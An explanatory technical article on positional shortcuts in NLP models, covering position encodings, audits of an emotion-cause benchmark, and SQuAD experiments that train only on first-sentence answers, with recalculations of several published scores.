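# Positional Shortcuts in Text Classification and Extraction

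## What a positional shortcut is

A positional shortcut is a rule a model learns from its training data that predicts from where something appears in a text and fails when the usual arrangement changes. Models can learn such rules when they sort documents or parts of documents into categories, and when they extract names, causes or answers. If the answers in a training set always come from the first sentence, a model can score well by choosing a plausible answer from that sentence without using the rest of the passage. In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained question-answering models on such data and found that the models kept favouring the first sentence when the answers were elsewhere.

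Positional shortcuts are a form of shortcut learning. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. Their toy example involves location, though in images. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with every star in the top right or bottom left of the picture and every moon in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing on pictures with a different layout. Shape, location or the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) could each have separated the training pictures, and nothing in the data marked shape as the feature that mattered.

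An ordinary test set could not have exposed that rule. Researchers usually make one by splitting a single collection at random, so the test pictures have the same layout as the training pictures. To expose a shortcut, researchers need out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different distribution than the training data. For positional shortcuts, these are mainly texts with a different arrangement of positions.

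Some shortcuts in text do not involve position. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) inserted the word "honestly" into Yelp reviews at a rate that depended on the star rating. They added it to no one-star reviews, to all five-star reviews, and at intermediate rates to the reviews in between. They then fine-tuned BERT, a Google language model, on these reviews (fine-tuning is further training on labelled examples of one task). BERT predicted the rating correctly for 63% of test reviews with the same pattern and for 36% when the pattern was reversed. Their classification of shortcuts has categories for word occurrence, style and subject matter, but not for position.

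*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses "spurious correlation" for a link in the data between the label and a feature irrelevant to the task, and "shortcut" for a model's reliance on that link. Similarly, a positional cue is any information about location that correlates with the label in the training data, and a positional shortcut is a model's reliance on such a cue. A training set can contain many positional cues that a given model doesn't use. According to the survey, some spurious correlations exist in the world, as when writers habitually state a cause just before the reaction to it, and others come from sampling, as when someone builds a data set only from passages with the answer at the top. Whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task, so a cue that misleads in one application can be legitimate evidence in another.

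### Extraction as classification

Most extraction models work by classifying pieces of text. In extractive question answering, the model receives a question and a passage, then chooses where in the passage the answer starts and ends. Ko and colleagues point out that the number of options is proportional to the length of the passage, which makes the task far easier than composing an answer from a whole vocabulary.

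Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, give the standard recipe. The network turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, T_i for the token at place i. Fine-tuning adds a start vector S and an end vector E. The probability that the answer starts at token i is

P_i = exp(S · T_i) / Σ_j exp(S · T_j),

where the sum runs over all tokens in the passage. An analogous formula covers the end. A candidate answer running from i to j gets the score S · T_i + E · T_j, with j no earlier than i, and the highest score wins. The place i has no separate term of its own in these formulas. If the model prefers early answers, the preference has to come through the token vectors, which carry information about order as well as meaning.

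Entity recognition tags each token as a person, organisation, place, or none of these. In emotion cause extraction, annotators mark an emotion word in a document, and the model decides whether each clause states the cause of that emotion. Ding and Kejriwal (2020), in *An Experimental Study of The Effects of Position Bias*, found that, in a Chinese news benchmark for this task, a clause's position alone was a strong predictor of whether it stated the cause.

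Plain accuracy over clauses is a poor score for such a task. In a four-clause document with one cause, a program that answers "no" every time is right about three clauses and useless. Researchers therefore use precision, the share of proposed items that are correct, and recall, the share of annotated items that the model finds. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

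F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which lies closer to the lower of the two. One rule-based method in the comparison by Ding and Kejriwal had a precision of 67.5% and a recall of 42.9%, for an F1 of 52.4%.

In question answering, F1 counts words instead. Precision is the share of words in the predicted answer that also occur in the reference answer, recall is the share of words in the reference answer that also occur in the prediction, and the reported score is the average F1 over questions. If a model returns "in 1924" and the reference is "1924", precision is one half, recall is one and F1 is two thirds. Because the score includes partial credit, it is not the percentage of questions answered correctly. It is also not directly comparable to an F1 for clauses, which uses a different unit.

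### Absolute and relative position

Take a short text in four clauses, modelled on an example from the emotion-cause benchmark:

1. The two had been a couple for years.
2. When she left for college,
3. he drove her to the shops to buy what she needed,
4. and this touched her.

Clause 4 expresses the emotion and clause 3 states its cause. The absolute position of the cause, counted from the start, is 3. Its relative position is its signed distance from an anchor, here the emotion clause, and equals −1. Adding "It was September." at the front changes the absolute position to 4 but leaves the relative position at −1. If the writer instead opens with "She was touched" and then gives the reason, the relative position becomes +1.

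The two kinds of position therefore support different shortcuts, which fail under different changes to the text. Adding an introduction breaks "choose something from the first sentence" but not "choose the clause before the emotion", which fails when the explanation follows the emotion.

In question answering, the anchor is an overlap word, meaning a word that appears in both the question and the passage. *Look to the Right* (Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2022) defines the relative position d of an answer by its nearest overlap word. If that word comes before the answer, d is the word's index minus the index of the answer's first word. If it comes after the answer, d is its index minus the index of the answer's last word. If it is inside the answer, d = 0. In one of the paper's examples, the answer is "1924" and the passage has "in 1924", with "in" also present in the question, so d = −1.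 Here d gives the anchor's position relative to the answer, so its sign is the reverse of the one used in cause extraction, where −1 means that the cause comes just before the emotion clause.

### How a transformer receives order

BERT and most other current language models are transformers, which process the tokens of an input together through a mechanism called attention. Each token yields a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The weight that token m gives to token n grows with the dot product of m's query and n's key, and the output for m is the weighted sum of the values. This computation does not use token order. *Position Information in Transformers* (Dufter, Schmitt and Schütze, 2021) shows that shuffling the inputs of a plain transformer shuffles its outputs in the same way. Such a model would give "cat" the same vector in "the cat chases the dog" as in "the dog chases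 the cat". A position encoding supplies the missing order, and designers have developed several kinds.

BERT uses learned absolute embeddings. It gives each token a position ID, learns one vector for each of 512 IDs, and adds that vector to the token's own. Dufter and colleagues expand the resulting first-layer attention score between two tokens into four terms: one pairs word with word, two pair a word with a position, and one pairs position with position. The last term does not depend on the words, so the model can attend to a position regardless of which token is there. The original transformer paper also offered fixed position vectors built from sine waves.

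*Relative encodings* adjust attention according to the distance between two tokens. The T5 language model, for example, adds a learned number to each attention score. Small distances each have their own number, and a range of larger distances shares one.

*Rotary encodings (RoPE)* rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. The dot product of a query at position m and a key at position n then depends on position only through the difference m − n (*Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding*, 2026). The rotation leaves the length of the vectors unchanged. *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes RoPE as a core component of modern transformers for language, vision and 3D data.

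*Linear distance penalties (ALiBi).* *Train Short, Test Long* (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2021) replaces position vectors with a penalty that lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. Each attention head (one of several parallel attention computations) has its own fixed slope, from 1/2 down to 1/256 in a model with eight heads. The penalty for a token ten places back is 5 in the head with the steepest slope and about 0.04 in the head with the shallowest.

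Models that generate text from left to right use a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. This mask alone carries information about order. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained such models without position encodings and found them competitive with standard ones. Absolute position could be recovered from the models' internal vectors. The researchers conjecture that a token's position can be inferred from how many earlier tokens it can attend to. Models like BERT, which attend in both directions, lose order altogether without position encodings, as *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) explains.

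Whether a model uses absolute or relative position encodings does not determine which positional shortcuts it can learn. BERT's input always begins with the same special token, so a token's distance from that marker is effectively its absolute position. Given this input format, a model with purely relative encodings can still learn to choose from the first sentence. Conversely, a model with absolute embeddings can use the positions of a clause and its anchor to work out the distance between them.

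### The problem in formal terms

A positional shortcut does its damage when the link between position and label changes while the link between content and label holds. Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022), in *Nuisances via Negativa*, give a general form for problems of this type. Write y for the label, x* for the content that determines it, z for a "nuisance" (a feature whose relation to the label varies from one setting to another) and x for the full input. Every setting D then has the distribution

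p_D(y, z, x*, x) = p(y, x*) · p_D(z | y) · p(x | z, x*).

Only the middle factor carries the subscript D. Their examples of z include image backgrounds and word overlap between sentences. With position as z, the formula states that causes are still causes in new data, and read the same, but turn up in other places. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the label given the position then changes too:

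p_train(y | z) ≠ p_test(y | z).

Real text fits this only roughly, because moving a clause can disturb pronouns and connectives, and hence what the clause conveys.

Suppose that 100 training documents each contain one emotion clause and one cause, and that the cause comes just before the emotion clause in 80 of them. A position rule, "always choose the clause before the emotion clause", is right 80 times. A rule based on the clauses' content is right 75 times and is equally accurate wherever the cause appears. In new documents from another source, the cause comes just before the emotion clause only 25 times in 100.

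| Rule | Training documents | Cause just before anchor (80) | Cause elsewhere (20) | New documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | 80% | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| Reads the text | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The position rule scores five points higher in training, so training that rewards correct answers favors it. It would also score five points higher, on average, on a random held-out sample from the same source. Each rule proposes exactly one clause per document and each document has exactly one cause, so precision, recall and F1 all equal the percentages in the table. Scoring documents separately by the position of the cause reveals the problem without new data, as the middle columns show, provided that enough documents have the cause in the less common position.

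Trained models rarely follow only one rule. A model that used the position rule on a random 60% of documents and read the text of the other 40% would score 78% on the training documents and 45% on the new ones, a drop of 33 points.

The position rule's accuracy could also fall below 25%. If every document had four candidate clauses, blind guessing would score 25%, and the position rule would do worse than that if the cause stood before the anchor only 10 times in 100. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, prove that an ideal learner can also do worse than guessing. In their numerical example, the best possible predictor for the training distribution performs worse on the test distribution than one that ignores its input.

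Adding more data of the same kind is not guaranteed to remove a positional shortcut. *Nuisances via Negativa* (2022) proves that for any learning algorithm there is a family of settings in which one predictor is 90% accurate everywhere, but the algorithm, after training on one setting, cannot exceed 50% accuracy on some other. The proof constructs two families that require opposite predictions but share one setting, so training data from that setting cannot reveal which family is the true one. A corpus in which every cause precedes its emotion is similarly ambiguous because it fits "causes explain emotions" and "causes come first" equally well. Choosing between them requires information beyond the labelled examples, such as knowledge that position may vary.

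### Two look-alikes

Models can also do badly on text in certain places without having learned any link between place and label.

Many models perform worse on inputs longer than those they were trained on. Press and colleagues call the ability to keep performing well on such inputs extrapolation. They trained a language model with sine-wave position vectors on 512-token inputs. It predicted text slightly better with up to 20 extra tokens, held steady to about 50, and then got worse. A model with learned absolute embeddings cannot handle longer inputs at all, because it has no vector for position 513 if training stopped at 512. These failures can occur even without a skewed training set, meaning one whose labelled items cluster in one or a few positions.

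In practice the two problems overlap. *Impact of Position Bias on Language Models in Token Classification* (Ben Amor, Granitzer and Mitrovic, 2023) reports that 80% of the sequences in CoNLL03, a standard news data set for entity recognition, have 25 words or fewer, and only 3.5% have 50 or more. Names were therefore rare at word 60 in training, but so were all other words. In the paper's opening example, BERT tagged "Bitar", a person, as an organisation once another sentence preceded the original one. The extra sentence changed the name's position, the input's length and the surrounding context, so we can't tell from the error alone which change caused it. A cleaner test keeps inputs within the lengths seen in training and varies only the labelled item's position.

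The other look-alike is a general preference for early or late text that a model acquires in pretraining, when it learns from large amounts of unlabelled text before fine-tuning. Architecture can produce a similar preference. For example, ALiBi's penalties favour nearby tokens even before training. Such a preference may hurt accuracy in the same places as a positional shortcut, but it does not come from the task's labels. The two can be distinguished by fine-tuning one copy of a model on answers found only in first sentences and another on answers found only in last sentences. A learned shortcut should make the copies choose answers from opposite ends of the passage, whereas a general preference should shift both copies' choices in the same direction.

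## How much can be predicted from position alone

Researchers can look for positional cues in a data set before they train any large model. The simplest check is to count where the labelled items appear. A stricter check is to build a position-only model, a predictor that receives locations but none of the words, and score it like any other system. If it scores well, knowing where answers tend to be is enough to do well on the benchmark.

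### Emotion causes in Chinese news

The clearest case is the emotion-cause benchmark that Ding and Kejriwal audited. Gui and colleagues built it in 2016 from 20,000 articles of Chinese city news. They searched the articles for the 10,259 keywords in an emotion dictionary and found 15,687 matches. They kept a few clauses on either side of each match and manually discarded the matches that conveyed no real emotion. That left 2,105 instances, 59 of which have two or three causes, for a total of 2,167 causes.

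More than half of the causes are in the clause just before the emotion clause, and almost a quarter are in the emotion clause itself. The last column of the table shows a rebalanced version that Ding and Kejriwal made from the same data.

| Position of the cause relative to the emotion clause | Original | Rebalanced |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more clauses before | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Two clauses before | 8.12% | 18.87% |
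| One clause before | 54.45% | 22.07% |
| Same clause | 23.58% | 21.69% |
| One clause after | 7.47% | 20.41% |
| Two or more clauses after | 3.2% | 8.8% |

Ding and Kejriwal's position-only model, which picks one clause per instance, reached an F1 of 54.3% on 25 random test sets, each a tenth of the data. Among older methods that use the text, hand-written rules scored 52.4%, a method using commonsense knowledge 38.9%, and the two combined 53.7%. Only a machine-learning classifier built on both beat the position-only model, with 56.0%.

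The 54.3% does not fit the procedure in the paper, however. Ding and Kejriwal write that they drew each guess at random in proportion to the published distribution. If causes stand at position k with probability p_k, and the guesses do too, a guess is right with probability

Σ p_k² = 0.5445² + 0.2358² + 0.0812² + 0.0747² + … ≈ 0.365.

Allowing for the instances with several causes, that gives an F1 of about 37%. Always choosing the clause before the emotion clause would find 1,180 of the 2,167 causes with 2,105 guesses, for a precision of 56.1%, a recall of 54.5% and an F1 of 55.2%. The reported score is within a point of this, and random test sets of about 210 instances could easily produce a difference that small. The sampling method would do better if it drew only from clauses that exist in a short document, but not well enough to reach the reported score. If it could choose only from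 the emotion clause and the two before it, it would be right about 48% of the time.

This calculation is not in the paper and uses only its published percentages. It suggests that the program in effect chose the most common position. The audit's main finding still holds, but it is simpler than the paper presents it. A fixed rule that ignores the text matches most of the older methods.

### Where the skew comes from

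This is partly because of how Chinese news writers state causes. Many put the reason in a separate clause and follow it with the reaction, as in the translated example "For his son's irrational behavior, Gang Luo became very angry." Ding and Kejriwal counted words that signal a cause: prepositions such as "for", conjunctions such as "because", the verb "make", verbs for mentioning or recalling something, and verbs for hearing, seeing or learning it. They found these cues in 51% of the causes one clause before the emotion. The largest group, at 15%, was the verbs of hearing, seeing and learning, which are common in news reports about people receiving good or bad news. A similar list covered 87% of the causes inside the emotion clause.

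The constructions are common in the two favoured positions, but these counts don't show that they produce the skew, because Ding and Kejriwal did not count the same words beside causes in other positions or in clauses that state no cause. Ding and Kejriwal also attribute the skew to the uniform style of a single news source, which is plausible, but they had no second genre to compare. The way Gui and colleagues extracted the text may also have contributed, since any cause outside the extracted clauses was left out of the data.

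### Taking the favourite position away

To find out how much neural models gained from the skew, Ding and Kejriwal discarded instances at random until causes were about as common two clauses before the emotion clause, one clause before it and inside it as they were one clause after it. This left 779 instances. They then compared three models that all receive each clause's relative position as an input. PAE encodes each clause with a recurrent network that reads its words in order. PAE-DGL adds information about the labels of other clauses. RTHN puts a transformer on top of recurrent networks to relate the clauses to one another.

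| Model | F1, original | F1, rebalanced | Drop in points | Lead over position-only, original | Lead over position-only, rebalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position-only | 54.3% | 24.0% | 30.3 | – | – |
| PAE | 68.4% | 38.5% | 29.9 | 14.0 | 14.5 |
| PAE-DGL | 72.1% | 41.0% | 31.2 | 17.8 | 16.9 |
| RTHN | 76.2% | 54.5% | 21.7 | 21.8 | 30.4 |

In the published scores, PAE and PAE-DGL lost about as many points as the position-only model did, so their leads over it hardly changed. RTHN lost fewer, so its lead grew. Ding and Kejriwal conclude that the models' high accuracy comes mainly from position rather than a deep grasp of meaning. The scores fit this conclusion best for PAE and PAE-DGL. RTHN still found more than half of the causes when no single position held even a quarter of them, so it must have learned a good deal from the text.

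But the rebalancing changed the amount of data as well as the positions. If the models trained on nine tenths of each version, they had about 1,890 training instances before the rebalancing and about 700 after, and neural networks usually do worse with less data regardless of position. A random sample of 779 instances from the original benchmark would have separated the two effects, but the paper reports no such control.

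Ding and Kejriwal also made four intermediate versions in which the share of causes one clause before the emotion falls from 54% to 28%. F1 fell steadily across them, more for PAE and PAE-DGL than for RTHN. These versions have the same problem. The share of causes two clauses after the emotion rises from 2.2% to 5.1%. If none of these were removed, that rise implies that the most balanced version had only about 940 causes left.

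On the rebalanced data, all three models had a precision of about 55%. RTHN's recall was also 55%, but PAE's was 31% and PAE-DGL's 33%, because these two models proposed far fewer causes than there were. They may have proposed so few because they had lost their best cue, or because they had too few training examples.

Another result suggests that the models needed few examples to learn about position. Ding and Kejriwal made subsets in which every cause has the same position, and F1 scores on these ranged from about 90% to 99%. The subset with causes one clause after the emotion can have contained only about 160 causes, yet all three models scored at least 95% on it. A single position rule solves such a subset. Learning to recognise causes from their wording probably takes more examples.

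The paper reports an average decrease of 18 percent on the rebalanced data. In the table, F1 scores fall by an average of 27.6 points, or 38 percent of their original values. Precision falls by an average of 18.4 points, so the 18 percent figure may refer to precision.

### Counts from question answering and entity recognition

Answer positions are skewed in other benchmarks too, but a predictor that uses only position gains less from the skew. SQuAD is a large set of questions about Wikipedia passages, with answers marked in the text. Ko and colleagues found 28,263 of its 87,599 training answers (32%) in the first sentence of the passage. Another 20,593 (24%) are in the second sentence, 15,567 (18%) in the third, 10,379 (12%) in the fourth and 12,610 (14%) further on. In the development set, which researchers use for testing, 3,637 of 10,570 answers (34%) are in the first sentence.

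Some of this decline is unavoidable. Not every passage has a fifth sentence, so even answers placed at random would appear less often in later sentences. In SQuAD, a model that has guessed the right sentence must still pick out the right words, whereas in the emotion task it only has to choose the right clause.

Relative position in SQuAD is measured from the overlap word nearest the answer. Shinoda and colleagues counted 33,256 training answers to the right of that word, 25,191 to its left and 21,266 that contain it. The word is directly next to the answer in 30,003 cases. These cases and the answers that contain an overlap word make up 64% of the 79,713 answers counted. Answers in three other question-answering benchmarks (NewsQA, TriviaQA and NaturalQuestions) also cluster close to overlap words, though the distributions differ.

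The 64% does not by itself show that distance is a strong cue, because overlap words include common words like "in" and "the", and many phrases that are not answers are also close to an overlap word. An audit would need the same count for randomly chosen phrases to show how much the distance helps. Shinoda and colleagues built a position-only model whose only input is which words overlap, but they used it to train other models.

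As the previous section noted, 80% of CoNLL03 sequences have 25 words or fewer, which is typical of entity recognition. Ben Amor and colleagues report 74% for OntoNotes 5.0, a larger entity data set. The figures for two part-of-speech data sets are 82% (English web text) and 86% (tweets). In CoNLL03, more than half of the person names fall in the first five words of their sequence. Names of laws in OntoNotes are spread much more evenly over the first 40 words.

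The figure for person names is the probability that a name appears early in a sequence, but prediction requires the probability that an early word is a name. If every sequence had exactly ten words, half of all words would be among the first five, so finding half of the names there would provide no positional cue. Most CoNLL03 sequences have ten words or fewer, according to Ben Amor and colleagues, so much of the clustering may reflect short sequences. This problem does not arise in the emotion benchmark, because nearly every instance has exactly one cause and the model makes one guess. The share of causes in a position is therefore also the share of correct guesses from always choosing that position.

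### Text order and the order of events

Temporal relation extraction has a different cue, the order in which the text mentions events. A model receives a passage with two marked events and decides which happened first. Stories often tell events in the order they happened, and Yao and Huang (2018), in *Temporal Event Knowledge Acquisition via Identifying Narratives*, used this to collect "before" and "after" knowledge from 287,000 narrative paragraphs, which improved a classifier of temporal relations. But a model can also answer "before" for whichever event the text mentions first, without working out what happened. *Extracting or Guessing?* (2022) attributes one of its example predictions to this kind of statistical regularity.

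Fang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?*, measured how often the order in which a text mentions two events matches the order in which they happened. In MATRES, a benchmark of event pairs, the event mentioned first happened first in 50% of pairs and later in 32%, and the rest are simultaneous or unclear. Answering "before" every time gives a micro-F1 of 52.3%, which here is the share of pairs answered correctly. After fine-tuning, RoBERTa-large, a BERT-type model, scored 76.8% on pairs that follow text order and 59.2% on pairs that don't.

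That gap of 17.6 points could come from reliance on text order or from a preference for the most common label. Fang and colleagues report that 52.3% of pairs are labelled "before", and 477 of their 1,000 sampled pairs go against text order. Since 523 and 477 add up to exactly 1,000, the data apparently list the events of each pair in text order, so the pairs that follow text order are the ones labelled "before". A model that favours the most common label would then show the same gap. Reversing the two events in half of the pairs would distinguish the two explanations, because "after" would become the answer that agrees with text order in those pairs.

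Fang and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5. It was right on 85.8% of the pairs that follow text order and on 2.6% of the others, so it must have answered "before" nearly every time. They did not fine-tune it on the MATRES labels, so its preference for "before" is not evidence of a shortcut learned from them.

### A cue in the data and a cue in use

A successful position-only model shows that a shortcut is available, but not whether a model that also sees the words uses it. Researchers have debated the same question in natural language inference, where a model decides whether a premise supports a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The people who wrote the hypotheses left patterns in them that predict the label. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, found that a model with only the hypothesis got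 70% right on the SNLI benchmark, compared with 91% for a model with both sentences.

Srikanth and Rudinger then built a test of 600 examples, half from SNLI and half from a related task, starting from examples that a simple model or one with partial input had classified correctly. They kept the revealing sentence and rewrote its context so that the correct label changed. A model that relied on the revealing sentence alone would keep its old answer. The model with the full input was right at least 75% of the time for seven of the eight kinds of label change, but 42% of the time for the eighth, in which a neutral pair became one where the premise supports the hypothesis. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong partial-input score is a warning that a model with the full input may rely on the same cues, but doesn't prove that it does. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs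 with Counterfactuals* (2023) looked at more tasks and data sets and found that models with the full input may still rely on such cues, depending on the task and the data.

A low position-only score does not rule out a positional shortcut. Suppose the cause comes before the emotion whenever the text contains "hear" and after it otherwise, with both cases equally common. Position alone would identify the right clause only half the time, but a model could get every case right by checking for "hear" and choosing the clause before or after the emotion accordingly, without understanding either clause.

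Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) separate the two questions automatically in *UNMASK*. First, a language model proposes surface patterns, such as "the hypothesis contains a negation", as small programs that return true or false for any text. Statistical tests select the patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another. Then a language model edits examples to remove a pattern while preserving their meaning, and a different language model checks the edits. Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as one the classifier uses if the classifier's probability for the associated label drops reliably after the edits.

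On MNLI, another natural language inference benchmark, the procedure narrowed 625 proposed patterns to ten that correlate with a label. BERT used nine of the ten and RoBERTa six, although both had trained on the same data. The pattern with the strongest correlation was "always", "all" or "every" in the premise with "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis. The odds of a contradiction were ten times as high when this pattern was present, but the test did not show that either model used it.

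That last result is weak because the test may have had too few examples to detect a real effect. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, but removing it still lowered the probability of "contradiction" by 7.4 points on average, more than for two patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava did confirm for BERT. The measured effects can also be too large, because the edits often remove several patterns together and cannot hold the rest of the text fixed.

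None of the ten patterns concerns position. A small program could easily encode the pattern that an answer is in the first sentence, so the first part of the procedure would also work for position. The second part would need a different edit that moves the answer without changing its words, as other researchers have done by swapping clauses in the emotion benchmark.

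## Training on examples whose answers share one position

Researchers can test whether a positional cue changes what a model learns by creating the cue themselves. They keep only the training examples whose answers are in a chosen position, train a model on them, and test it on answers in every position. They also train a second copy on a random sample of the same size. If both copies do well in the chosen position but the first does much worse elsewhere, the amount of training data cannot be the reason for the gap.

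### Answers from the first sentence

Ko and colleagues applied this design to SQuAD, which suits it because most of the questions can be answered from a single sentence. They kept the 28,263 training questions whose answers are in the first sentence of the passage and trained three models on them: BiDAF, an older model whose recurrent networks read words in sequence; BERT, which has absolute position embeddings; and XLNet, a pretrained transformer with relative position encodings. The table gives F1 on the whole development set, where 34% of answers are in the first sentence.

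| Training data | BiDAF | BERT | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of SQuAD (87,599 questions) | 76.46 | 88.63 | 89.24 |
| Random sample of 28,263 | 70.52 | 85.06 | 88.32 |
| First-sentence answers only (28,263) | 27.92 | 37.48 | 45.27 |
| First-sentence answers, passages cut after that sentence | 63.21 | 81.18 | 82.84 |
| First-sentence answers, sentences shuffled | 65.20 | 81.90 | 86.18 |

BERT's score fell 3.6 points when it was trained on less data, and another 47.6 points when all the training answers were in the first sentence. The two drops were 5.9 and 42.6 points for BiDAF, and 0.9 and 43.1 points for XLNet.

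Scoring the development set by answer position shows where the filtered models failed.

| Model trained on first-sentence answers | Answer in first sentence | Answer elsewhere | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 72.91 | 4.34 | 27.92 |
| BERT | 85.81 | 12.12 | 37.48 |
| XLNet | 87.24 | 16.77 | 45.27 |

When the answer was outside the first sentence, BERT's answer exactly matched the correct one for 7.1% of questions, and BiDAF's did for 0.66% (about 46 of 6,933).

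Because F1 in question answering is an average over questions, the overall score is a weighted average of the other two:

F1_all = 0.344 × F1_first + 0.656 × F1_elsewhere.

For BERT this gives 0.344 × 85.81 + 0.656 × 12.12 ≈ 37.5, which matches the published score. The overall score therefore depends on where the answers are in the test set as well as on the model. If only a tenth of the test answers were in the first sentence, the same BERT model would score about 19.5.

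The formula gives XLNet an overall score of 41.0, but the published score is 45.27, so at least one of the three published XLNet scores must be wrong. If the overall and first-sentence scores are right, XLNet scored about 23 on the other answers, not 16.77. That would still be a sharp drop, but the discrepancy makes comparisons between XLNet and BERT less certain.

XLNet kept more of its accuracy than BERT, and Ko and colleagues credit its relative position encodings with reducing the problem somewhat. But the two models also differ in their pretraining, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the encodings. BiDAF also learned to answer from the first sentence, although it has no position encodings and gets word order from its recurrent networks.

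Tran and Kretchmar (2023) repeated the experiment in *Single-Sentence Reader* with the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT. Their filtered set had 27,929 questions, as did their control set, which mixed answers from all positions.

| Model | Filtered training, answer in first sentence | Filtered training, answer elsewhere | Control, answer elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 87.3 | 17.5 | 84.8 |
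| BERT-large | 90.9 | 17.5 | 89.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 91.6 | 34.3 | 90.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | 93.8 | 22.2 | 93.2 |
| SpanBERT-base | 90.3 | 26.0 | 89.0 |
| SpanBERT-large | 92.6 | 20.2 | 92.5 |

All six models failed in the same way. The larger versions scored higher than the smaller ones in the control condition, but after filtered training, none of them did better than its smaller counterpart on answers outside the first sentence. On first-sentence answers, the filtered models averaged 91.1 and the controls 90.3, so a test set with only such answers would have made the filtered models look slightly better.

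### Cutting and shuffling the passages

The random sample controls for the amount of data, but filtering by position may also select for content. The opening sentence of a Wikipedia passage often introduces its subject, so questions about that sentence may differ from questions about later ones. A model trained only on questions about opening sentences might do poorly on questions about later sentences even if it had learned nothing about position.

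Ko and colleagues tested this explanation by shuffling the sentences of each training passage, which spread the answers over the passage, while keeping the same 28,263 questions and answers. BERT's F1 rose from 37.48 to 81.90, about three points below the score with the random sample, so most of the loss must have come from the arrangement of the text. The remaining three points could come from a difference in the questions or from damage that shuffling does to the text, such as putting "she" before the name it refers to.

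The other variant cut each training passage after its first sentence. The answers kept their original positions, all in the first sentence. Yet BERT scored 81.18 on the complete passages of the development set, so a lack of training answers in later sentences is not enough to cause the collapse.

The difference comes from the text around the answer. BERT predicts where an answer starts by dividing probability among all the tokens of the passage. A model trained on complete passages therefore learns from every example to give low scores to everything after the first sentence, whereas cut passages have no later text to score. Ko and colleagues conclude that what matters is where the answers fall relative to the full length of the input.

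They do not recommend either variant as a solution. Models trained on shuffled or cut passages can't learn to combine information across sentences, and finer patterns, such as answers clustering at certain word positions within a sentence, could still bias them.

### Measurements inside BERT

Ko and colleagues also looked for traces of the shortcut in BERT's internal vectors. Each word enters the network as an embedding w_i, and each layer l turns it into a new vector h_i^l that also reflects the context. They measured how much "word information" survives by the cosine similarity between the two:

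sim_i^l = (w_i · h_i^l) / (‖w_i‖ ‖h_i^l‖).

A similarity near 1 means the vector still points in almost the same direction as the original embedding. The similarity at each word position was averaged over the development passages for three versions of BERT: before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning on all of SQuAD, and after fine-tuning on examples whose answers are in the first sentence.

In the last layer, the model trained on first-sentence answers had higher similarities at the start of the passage than the model trained on all of SQuAD, and the values fell after the first few words. This imbalance grew from the earlier layers to the later ones.

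For each layer, they then computed Spearman's rank correlation between each word's similarity and the model's score for that word as the start of the answer. This correlation is 1 when two quantities put the words in the same order and near 0 when the orders are unrelated. It was much higher in the model trained on first-sentence answers, especially in the last few layers, and scores for the end of the answer showed the same pattern. Ko and colleagues conclude that this model's predictions rely heavily on information from the first few words.

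The measurements fit that conclusion but don't establish it. If a model gives early words both high similarities and high answer scores, the two will correlate even if neither affects the other. A vector can also carry information about a word without pointing in the same direction as its embedding. The two fine-tuned models differed in the amount of training data as well as in answer position. When Ko and colleagues added a training penalty meant to even out the similarities, F1 on answers outside the first sentence rose only from 12.1 to 15.7, which suggests the uneven similarities are more a symptom than the cause.

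### Other sentences and other data sets

The first sentence is a special case because it always starts at the same place. Ko and colleagues therefore made similar training sets whose answers all fall in a particular later sentence, and released all five sets in the public repository *position bias*. The scores below are again F1 on the whole development set.

| Training answers in | Questions | BiDAF | BERT | XLNet |
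|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 28,263 | 27.92 | 37.48 | 45.27 |
| Second | 20,593 | 25.74 | 43.14 | 55.01 |
| Third | 15,567 | 19.04 | 52.89 | 54.56 |
| Fourth | 10,379 | 16.50 | 58.01 | 58.74 |
| Fifth or later | 12,610 | 19.65 | 66.69 | 66.67 |

BERT scored higher the later the training answers appeared, even though the training sets mostly became smaller. The overall scores understate this improvement, because later sentences also contain fewer of the test answers. Suppose that each BERT model scored about 85 on answers in its own training position, and that the development answers are spread over the sentences like the training answers. By the weighted average above, F1 on all other answers would then be roughly 30 for the model trained on second sentences, 46 for third, 54 for fourth, and 64 for fifth or later. The measured F1 for the model trained on first sentences was 12.

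Ko and colleagues attribute the trend to blurred sentence boundaries. A fourth sentence may start at word 40 in one passage and at word 90 in another, so "answer from the fourth sentence" is harder to learn than "answer from the beginning". The last set is also less skewed than the others because it pools several sentences.

BiDAF did not recover in the same way. It may have needed more examples, since its performance fell more than BERT's with the random sample of 28,263. The effect of set size in these rows is unknown because there are no random samples of 20,593, 15,567 and so on for comparison.

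Ko and colleagues repeated the experiment on NewsQA and NaturalQuestions, and BERT's performance dropped substantially on both, but in different patterns. NewsQA has questions about CNN articles, which they cut to fewer than 300 words, and NaturalQuestions has queries from Google's search engine.

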